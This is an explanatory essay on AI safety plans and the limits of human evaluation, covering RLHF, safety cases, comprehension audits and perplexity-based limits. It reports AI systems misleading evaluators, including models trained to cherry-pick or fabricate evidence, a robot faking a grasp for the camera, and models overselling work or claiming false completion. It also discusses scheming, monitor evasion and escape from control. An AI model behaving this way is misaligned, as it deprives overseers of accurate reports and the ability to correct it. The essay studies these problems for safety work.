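# What an AI safety plan must say about aligning systems humans cannot evaluate

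## Safety plans, alignment and the limits of human evaluation

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A system may be able to do what its developer wants and still do something else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses the word misalignment for cases in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. An AI system running a power grid makes a mistake, but is not misaligned in this sense, if it burns out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. A system is misaligned if it gives its overseers a confident answer that survives their checks and has the information to tell that the answer is wrong. An extreme form of misalignment is scheming, which *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl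 and colleagues, 2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A model that cheats on one test without such an objective is misbehaving but not scheming.

Developers train their models to be aligned, and check whether they are, largely by having people judge the models' output, sometimes with tools those people trust. This works as long as the judges can tell good work from bad. A safety plan is a developer's account of how it will keep its AI systems safe, up to and including superhuman systems, which outperform the best human experts in some domain. The plan therefore has to cover a period when human judges may no longer be able to tell good work from bad. An alignment method is a procedure meant to make a system pursue what its developers intend, or to show that it does. People disagree about whether a safety plan must name an alignment method that still works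 when human judgement fails.

### Training on human feedback

The usual way to get people's judgements into a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version, developed with DeepMind's safety team. To teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, the researchers repeatedly showed a person two short clips of its movements, and the person picked the one closer to a backflip. The software used these choices to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and then trained the robot to score highly. This took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

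Language models go through much the same process. Raters compare two responses to a prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns scores that account for their choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the chance that raters prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, raters choose each half the time, and if one leads by two points, they choose the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. Training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring responses while keeping it fairly close to the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of this training, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr),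 where r is the response's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores.

People still supply some of these judgements. Anthropic wrote in the 2026 system card for its Claude Opus 5 model (the document published with a model's release) that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

In the 2017 work, a robot learning to grasp an object was rewarded when a person who saw only video approved of its attempt. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. From that angle, a fake grasp earned the same approval as a real one. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth, but somebody first had to notice that the grasp was fake.

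Judges of language models' answers often favour agreement, and the two formulas show how training can amplify a small bias. Suppose that raters prefer an agreeable false answer to a blunt true one 60% of the time, and that before training the model gives each equally often. With β at 1, the trained model gives the false answer 60% of the time. With β at 5, it does so 88% of the time. Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have this bias. They took prompts in which the user pushes a false belief, generated 64 responses that went along with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The team then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the top score. Choosing from a larger batch produced more agreement with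 the false belief on the prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less on the rest. Optimising for human approval therefore pushed responses towards the truth on most prompts, but away from it on a large minority.

### Where checking stops being easier than doing

People can judge much work that they could not do themselves, which lets them train systems to do it. They can judge a backflip without gymnastic or programming skill, follow a proof they would never have found, and tell that a program crashes without knowing how to write one. Some of the game-playing agents that OpenAI trained on human feedback in 2017 already played better than people. Human evaluation therefore need not fail as soon as a system outperforms its judges.

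Human evaluation fails when the evaluator can no longer tell a right answer from a convincing one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to read it, run it and try it on their own test cases. The researchers compared the models before and after RLHF.

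On the reading task, with a reward model built for that task, approval rose by 6.0 percentage points after training while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before and 65.1% after. On programming, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with hardly any gain in correctness, and evaluators' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained models had learned to win approval from hurried readers by cherry-picking or making up evidence, and by writing programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests while still being partly wrong. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, while weasel words and empty rhetoric became more common on questions about politics.

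These models were small and the evaluators had little time. People without a time limit had determined the correct answers on the reading task, so in that setting the solution was to give the evaluators more time. That may not work for a superhuman system, because even the best expert might not be able to follow its work after a month of study. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, and harder still when the system works at machine speed and scale. For sufficiently powerful systems, their approach does not rely purely on human overseers.

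How soon this matters depends on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, place tasks on a spectrum, an idea borrowed from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to judge. Everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though hardly anyone can write down what makes it one. The worrying tasks are the hard-to-supervise fuzzy ones, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding what a set of experiments implies is often one of these. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium in which light waves were thought to travel. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiment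 of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up.

On crisp tasks, superhuman work need not be a problem. During 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades, and proof-checking programs confirmed some of those proofs step by step. These programs apply fixed logical rules, so the check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument. People must still check that the formal statement matches what they meant, but that is much less work than judging the proof.

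Nothing comparable exists for checking whether a model is honest. A tester can count how many of a model's answers are true, but honesty depends on whether the answers match what the model itself has worked out, and nobody has a formal definition of that which a program could check. Developers also can't test a powerful model by putting it in a position to do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the alignment of a sufficiently advanced system is not directly measurable. Researchers must rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately made misaligned, and readings of a model's internal states. Someone must then decide how much this evidence shows about the system that matters. That decision is itself a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, which Bowkis and colleagues argue undermines plans to automate alignment research. Physicists had time to correct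 their mistaken belief in the aether, but a mistake about alignment could be discovered by releasing a dangerous system.

By one researcher's account, current models already behave worse when their work is harder to check. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to score with a program. This is his experience and not a measurement, but it is the pattern that training with a flawed judge would produce.

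### The problem as OpenAI stated it in 2023

OpenAI itself has acknowledged this problem. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) said that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us" and concluded that the company's existing alignment techniques, including RLHF, would not scale to superintelligence. OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, and set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problem. A solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI folded the team's work into its other research groups, as Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported.

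Leike has since become more hopeful, though not about this part of the problem. In *Alignment is not solved*, written at Anthropic in January 2026, he reported that models had become much better aligned over six months of 2025, as measured by automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third grades the result. He also argued that people need not align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a trustworthy AI researcher, about as good as they are, to do it. But he described present work as alignment "on easy mode", because models were not really superhuman yet and people could still read and understand what they produced. He called the case where people cannot do so an unsolved problem. His team had spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Models have since become superhuman in mathematics, but that is the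 field where a program can check their work.

### Frameworks, plans and safety cases

Developers publish a lot about safety, but much of it does not try to answer the question that OpenAI raised in 2023. The most common document is the safety framework, which sets thresholds of dangerous capability and the safeguards a developer must have when a model crosses one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at the "Critical" threshold it requires safeguards during development as well. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic regularly tests its models against thresholds of catastrophic risk and publishes the findings. Such documents change often. OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new rules in California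 and the European Union, and by August it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A framework tells a developer when to stop or add protection, but it can do so without explaining how to align a model that has crossed the threshold. That explanation belongs in a safety plan, which covers the whole route to superhuman systems. The paper by Shah and colleagues comes closer to a plan. Google DeepMind keeps it separate from its Frontier Safety Framework, which the paper presents as the company's way of handling deliberate misuse. To guard against misalignment, the paper proposes training the model under better oversight, then monitoring it and restricting its access in case the training failed. The paper still doesn't cover the whole route, because it addresses systems that match or exceed the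 top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Shah and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps, so a developer can plan a few steps ahead and test as it goes.

A safety case is narrower than a safety plan. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In the simplest kind, the developer uses test results to argue that the model is unable to do the harm in question. Developers can no longer make that argument as models grow more capable, and they then have to argue that a model will not do harm even though it could. In the safety plan, the developer should explain where the evidence for this second argument would come from.

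A reviewer must first decide whether it is fair to require a safety plan to name an alignment method, when nobody can yet show that one works on superhuman systems. If it is fair, the reviewer should ask at what point, and on which tasks, the developer expects human evaluation to stop working. The plan could then choose among several methods. Weaker judges might supervise a stronger system with help from AI, or good behaviour learned on checkable tasks might carry over to tasks humans cannot check. A model's internal workings or written reasoning might provide evidence that its outputs cannot. AI systems might also do the alignment research themselves, in which case the reviewer must decide when a promise to do this counts as an answer. Other questions are how much detail the plan should give about its method, how anyone could test the method where no one knows the right answer, and whether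 the developer must rule out failure or can offer a record of success on real models. The reviewer also needs to know what the law and developers' own plans already say about these questions.

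## Whether a plan should have to name a method

A developer can write a long safety plan that covers tests, limits and monitoring but names no method for aligning systems whose work nobody can judge. Some critics think this omission disqualifies the plan. Others, including people who build AI systems, think that a developer who named a method now would be pretending to have one. A developer can also try to avoid the question by promising not to build systems whose work nobody can judge.

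### The case for requiring one

Outsiders cannot check a plan that gives no reason why it would work. In 2022 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, published a challenge on behalf of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They disagreed with OpenAI's alignment plan but praised the company for publishing it, and urged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. They argued that although events would not follow any plan, writing one forces developers to put their crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot contradictions and revise the plan as they learn more. They would accept a plan that branches where the developer is unsure or leaves sensitive details vague, but not a promise to build powerful AI first and be especially conscientious afterwards.

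When a plan names a method, researchers can test the assumptions behind it, which they cannot do with a promise to stay ahead of the risks. For example, a developer might plan to have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. This plan assumes that the judge can spot a lie more easily once the opposing system has pointed it out. Researchers can test that assumption today on questions whose answers they know, and if it is false, the developer must change its plan.

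Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that whoever approves a system should be able to explain its safety justification, reason and predict with it, challenge it and revise it. An approver has little to challenge if the justification doesn't cover why the system would behave well. Barrett and colleagues have so far tried their approach only on paper, and have not given their tests to a real decision-maker.

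A second argument concerns the burden of proof, which in other dangerous industries lies with whoever creates the risk. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) apply this principle to AI. They propose requiring developers to show a regulator that their activities keep certain risks below set thresholds. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. One example they draw on is nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. For AI systems escaping human control, they suggest a threshold of 1 in 100,000, but only as an illustration.

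Affirmative safety does not always require an alignment method. If a model is too weak to escape anyone's control, its developer can meet the threshold by showing that. When a model is stronger and people cannot judge its work, good-looking behaviour is poor evidence of safety, so Wasil and colleagues also consider evidence about the model's internals and how the developer trained it. The developer of such a model therefore needs an alignment method to meet the burden of proof.

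An affirmative standard, which requires developers to show that a system is safe, is very hard to meet. If failures occurred at random at a fixed rate, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. Nobody can safely run even one real trial of a system escaping human control. Reactor engineers can combine the failure rates of parts they understand, but nobody can yet do this for a large neural network. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for running a single project to build advanced AI, calls for strict adherence to an affirmative standard but concedes that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible before the models are trained.

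*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) defends putting the burden of proof on developers by arguing that precaution is a rule about who must prove what, not a prohibition. But a duty to prove safety first works as a ban until some developer can meet it. Many at MIRI would welcome a ban. Anyone who doesn't want one has to ask developers for something less than proof.

Michael Dickens, in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, complains instead that companies publish alignment roadmaps without admitting how risky they are. He wants every major safety proposal to begin with a disclaimer that the plan is frighteningly risky, that the company is not confident in it, and that it is the best option only because the world has not agreed on how serious the risk is. He calls the present silence a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which outsiders don't take the risk seriously, so nobody coordinates a slowdown,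 and safety-minded developers then feel forced to follow a dangerous plan.

This is an argument for candour more than for naming a method. The companies Dickens criticises have named a method, which is to use slightly superhuman AI to align more powerful AI. If readers mistake a named method for a solution, it can hide the difficulty as effectively as silence does. It is also unclear how much candour would achieve. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies kept competing to build more powerful systems.

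### The case for working it out step by step

Opponents of the requirement agree that developers need alignment methods, but think these should come from work on real models. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 research on human feedback, argued for this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky had written that a world that was going to survive would already have a written, public plan. Christiano doubted that surviving worlds have such a plan. He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters, but thought they could learn a great deal before then, for instance from toy models of alignment failures. He added that critics who dismiss an approach because today's version fails forget that future researchers will get to choose the details.

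In the discussion that followed, one participant remarked that the Wright brothers' plan for flight worked even though it would not have met Yudkowsky's standard. Another replied that Yudkowsky does not object to trial and error in general, but thinks it will not work for alignment, where the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again.

If Christiano is right, naming a method early could do harm. A company that announces its choice will hire for it, build tools for it and have to explain itself if it switches, so it may keep the method even after the evidence no longer supports it. OpenAI's record, though only one case, suggests that a public commitment can end too soon to have this effect. Its Superalignment team, which was meant to automate alignment research, lasted ten months.

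Christiano also saw the limits of iteration. He expected that developers could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time. If the problem proved severe and arrived quickly, he wrote, they would be much better off starting with "something that looks like it could work on paper", which is close to asking for a candidate method. Scott Alexander similarly argues in *Introducing Plan A* that people who plan to react to events as they come still need to know what they are aiming for.

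Iteration also works only on failures that somebody notices. OpenAI could fix the robot's fake grasp because a person saw that it was fake. On a task where people cannot tell good work from bad, every round of improvement can look like a success. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after a seal failed. Engineers had seen eroded seals on earlier flights that ended safely, and Feynman argued that those flights did not guarantee the next one would be safe unless the engineers completely understood the problem. Iteration is a good reason to keep the choice of method open only while people can still tell which methods are failing.

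### Whether a research roadmap is a plan

Rohin Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, defended the iterative view in an online exchange with several critics. He first disputed the common charge that every company's plan is to have AI systems do its alignment work, writing that this was not true of Google DeepMind. He thinks of AI help with research much like hiring. Hiring people gets more work done, but it brings risks, such as work that looks good only because the manager is bad at evaluating it. He said it would be very misleading to describe his safety plan as hiring people and having them do the work.

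One critic asked Shah whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence, since the paper sets aside "novel risks from superintelligence" for the future. Shah replied that, as far as he remembered, the phrase referred to risks other than misalignment. He thought the paper's defences against misalignment, mainly those meant to align the model itself, could scale to superintelligence, though he expected surprises. His own plan, if he had one, was to forecast capabilities and risks for some time ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat.

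Shah also answered the objection that developers get only one try. He agreed that an approach must at some point carry over from AI systems that could not take over to systems that could. But he thought this gap was much smaller than the one between Gemini 3, a Google model, and superintelligence. A developer that advances gradually will have tested its approach on a system only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one. This helps if people can still interpret the tests, but even a small increase in capability could leave them unable to.

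The critic then offered to bet, at odds of 10 to 1, that projects like Apollo and the Manhattan Project had early roadmaps. The critic defined a roadmap as a list of core technical problems and some plausible solutions to try, even if engineers later discarded all of them. Shah answered that the paper does contain a plan by that standard. He avoids the word "plan" because he thinks people in AI safety have given it a different meaning. He thinks it would be misleading but not wrong to say that Google DeepMind has no plan.

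Another critic pointed out that the paper relies partly on amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, but doesn't estimate how likely this research is to fail. Nor does it discuss what Google DeepMind would do then or whether it would be too late for a pause. Shah objected that people don't expect this of plans in other fields. He doubted that the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, had a long section on what to do if deadlock at the United Nations blocked inspections. The critic checked and found no such section, but argued that everyone could see that deadlock would mean a return to the nuclear arms race. By contrast, few people outside Google DeepMind could say what should happen if amplified oversight fell short, so they could hardly decide whether to let the company go ahead.

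Shah has a good case that the paper is a plan in the ordinary sense, since it sets out problems and names methods for tackling them. But his critic has the better argument about the consequences of failure. Governments could still negotiate other agreements after the Baruch Plan failed, whereas there may be no second attempt if an alignment method fails on a system that can take over.

### Promising not to build the system

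A developer that has no method can legitimately decline to build systems that would need one, but it has to spell out that commitment. It has to define the systems it will not build in terms that somebody can measure before training finishes. It needs to leave a margin for error and to cover systems it uses only internally as well as those it releases. It should also say who can check that it is keeping the commitment and what would have to be true before it built the systems it had ruled out.

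In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, so the proposed limit on computation is cautious. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations and would have exceeded the limit.

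Inspectors can measure computation far more easily than whether humans are still able to evaluate a model. But a fixed limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and soon afterwards developers could reach it without anyone's approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on more capable general AI. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that their agreement would forgo benefits and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

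They want to stop early because the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. A single developer that promises to stay within what humans can evaluate faces the same problem. It no longer has to show that a method works beyond that limit, but it must show that it will recognise the limit before crossing it. People whose judgement is failing may not notice. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators thought the models were getting better even as their own judgement got worse. The developer therefore needs tests that expose its evaluators' errors, or a cautious substitute such as a limit on computation.

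Delaying superintelligence doesn't remove the need for a method either. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, companies in several countries publish their research and advance slowly together, and superintelligence is not built until 2040. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox explain in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that development pauses in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts. Human evaluation might already have failed on some tasks by then, so Plan A needs alignment methods before the pause. It names some methods. Independently trained AI systems would monitor one another while teams of attackers tested these defences, and developers would use interpretability, better data and redesigned training to make expert-level systems honest.

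The MIRI proposal postpones the question for longer. It suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and there is an established consensus that methods for superintelligence work. A developer that promises to wait should say what evidence would end the wait, so it still has to describe what a successful method would have to show.

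A company can also break its promise not to build, or keep it while others go ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Dickens complains that Anthropic dropped its earlier commitments to pause development under certain conditions in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise not to build is worth much more if somebody outside the company can enforce it.

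### What a reviewer can fairly ask for

Much of this dispute comes from treating different demands as one. Naming a candidate method means saying which method the developer currently expects to use, on which tasks, and what must be true for it to work. The developer can name several candidates and change its mind later, so the argument for iteration is not a reason to refuse to name any. Christiano wanted something like this in advance, and Shah's paper largely provides it.

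Showing that the method works is much harder than naming one, and nobody can yet do it for systems whose work humans cannot evaluate. The burden-of-proof argument supports requiring developers to show this, but only when they propose to build or use such a system, which may be years after they write their plans. A reviewer who insists on proof before any further development is asking for a halt, and should argue for a halt explicitly.

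A developer doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to say what it will do if its method fails. It can state which results would make it abandon the method, what it would try next, and whether it would stop building in the meantime. A supplement to *AI 2040* attempts this for a responsible AI company. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the supplement is a very rough draft but includes notes on which decisions should change if events don't go as expected. Developers have less excuse for omitting this than any other part of a plan. Shah's critic looked for it in Google DeepMind's documents and could not find it.

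## Stating where human evaluation stops working

Readers of a safety plan that names an alignment method for work humans cannot evaluate will want to know when the developer expects to need it. "Once our models are superhuman" is too vague, because people can still judge much of what superhuman systems do. The answer also depends on who is checking, since a team with a week and good tools might find flaws in a program that one person would miss in ten minutes. A useful statement therefore names a task, the reviewers, their tools and time, and how much flawed work the developer is willing to let through. The developer can then test those reviewers on work from successively stronger models and estimate the capability level at which they will miss too much.

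### Four limits

As AI systems improve, people may become unable to do a task themselves, check the result unaided, check it with help from AI, or check results at the speed and volume AI systems produce them. People may not reach these four limits in that order.

Being unable to do a task matters least, as the machine-checked proofs of 2026 show. But people who stop doing a kind of work may get worse at checking it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster.

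Unaided human checking failed on some fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks long before AI, as the history of the aether suggests. AI can help reviewers, for instance by pointing them to the lines of a program most likely to be wrong. It stops helping when it misses the same flaws they do, or hides them, and reviewers who depend on it may not be able to tell. Some staff at AI companies already depend on it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff had no real choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read the first copy's output. Roon thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

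Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They looked for signs of this in about 2,100 open-source code repositories run by AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Somebody other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of code changes without detected AI use, the same share as before. But the number of review comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of its early 2024 level on these changes, and to 36% on changes with detected AI use. A developer that tracked only the share of changes reviewed would have missed this decline. The figures don't prove that reviewers paid less attention, since cleaner code would also attract fewer comments. AI companies may also review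 their private code differently.

These limits therefore arrive at different times in different fields. In mathematics, people can no longer do some of the work but can still check it by machine. In software, a good engineer can check almost any single change, but not thousands a day. In alignment research, people can do the work themselves but may still be unable to tell whether its conclusions are right. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives one reason to expect the gaps between fields to persist. He writes in *An Alien Mind* that current training methods generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than skills that are hard to measure. This is partly reassuring, because models improve more slowly where people are worst at checking them. But developers will also have the least idea how capable their models are in those fields. A single date or capability level for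 "the end of human evaluation" would hide these differences, so a plan needs to state the limit separately for each kind of work that matters to safety.

### Why a better model can make accepted work worse

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 5% of them flawed, and reviewers catch 90% of the flawed outputs and never reject good work. They let 5 of the 50 flawed outputs through, about 0.5% of the work they accept. Later, a better model produces 10,000 outputs, only 3% of them flawed, but the flaws are subtler and the reviewers are busier, so they catch only 60%. Now 120 of the 300 flawed outputs pass, so the share of accepted work that is flawed rises to about 1.2%, even though the model produces flawed outputs less often.

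In general, if a share p of outputs is flawed and reviewers catch a share c of the flaws, the flawed share of accepted work is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The reviewers would have to catch about 83% of the better model's flaws to keep accepted work as good as it was at first, and more than 98% to let through no more than five flawed outputs in total. For ordinary software bugs, the share of accepted work that is flawed may be the right thing to control. The total number of flawed outputs matters more if a single one could do great harm, as a sabotaged safety test might, and that total grows with volume even when the reviewers catch the same share of flaws.

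The reviewers rejected 4.5% of outputs at first and 1.8% later, so their records would make the model seem to have improved more than it really had. To notice the problem, the developer has to know the catch rate, which ordinary reviewing doesn't reveal.

### Four ways to tell that a limit is near

A developer can estimate the catch rate by planting a fair number of known errors in the outputs and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 90 out of 100, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%, and at 83% the reviewers in the example would barely be keeping up. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody knows how to plant. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation directs an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether its oversight catches the attempt. They think this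 mainly tests automated oversight, not whether the people involved understand the work.

Comprehension audits, proposed in October 2026, are meant to test whether a person or team understands the research they are responsible for. An auditor, preferably from outside the company, picks a piece of that research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. It may consist of hundreds of code changes or AI agent runs. The auditor studies it without telling the team, then calls them to a meeting at short notice, so that they have no time to learn what they should already have known. The meeting resembles an oral thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. The team may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

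For each important part of the design, the code and the research process, at least one person must show a thorough understanding. For the findings and the analysis of results, good familiarity is enough. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing the gaps, or a failure. A failure pauses further development of the work and any release that depends on it, including use inside the company, until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems and must withdraw the affected releases. A team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. If a team avoids the meeting, its work remains on hold until the meeting takes place.

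Auditors only need to examine a sample. If a share f of contributions would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When a quarter would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. When only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Detecting a widespread loss of understanding therefore takes far fewer audits than detecting an occasional one.

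Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried these audits at an AI company, and they call their grading criteria immature. More fundamentally, a team can understand how it built something and still be wrong about whether it is safe. The audits do not require anyone to explain a model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour, because nobody in the industry can. A team could therefore pass every audit while building a model whose alignment nobody can judge. Bodkin and colleagues present the audits as an early warning and a brake, and do not claim that they make automated research safe.

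An indicator that is easier to measure is the share of AI research that AI systems already do. By Anthropic's count, its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do this without understanding the result. They also found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said how high such figures would have to be to trigger a limit. A threshold would be a rough guide at best, since people might check a lot of AI work well or a little badly. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one AI researcher warned that the more concrete such a threshold becomes, the less it relates to the underlying danger. Its best use may be to trigger more demanding tests.

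The remaining indicator is monitorability, or how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions or internals. It is most relevant to checking with AI help, because the overseer is often another AI system reading the model's written reasoning. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring was diminishing. But even an overseer who can see what a model is doing may be unable to judge the result. A model might openly write out every step of an argument that no reviewer can follow. Monitorability is therefore better evidence of whether overseers would notice deception than of whether they would notice an honest mistake.

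Of these indicators, only planted errors give a number a developer could use in the formula above. The others can indicate problems that planted errors would miss.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI has suggested that the whole industry agree on evolving limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out the idea in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable.

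Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman do not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to those that didn't. They do suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which they describe as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

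Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Developers usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. For each token in a test text, the model gives some probability p to the token that really comes next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that number. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. At a probability of 90%, log-perplexity falls to about 0.11. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

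Pachocki (2026) argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* a week before Altman and Brockman's post, and published OpenAI's own scores. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be and doesn't propose that range as a limit. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning.

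Perplexity has advantages for this purpose because a developer can measure it before the later stages of training and write a threshold into a plan years ahead. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful while many other tests of AI have become obsolete. Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

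A limit based on perplexity alone leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to reason through problems and carry out tasks. Lorica writes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Such a limit would hardly have reflected the arrival of reasoning models.

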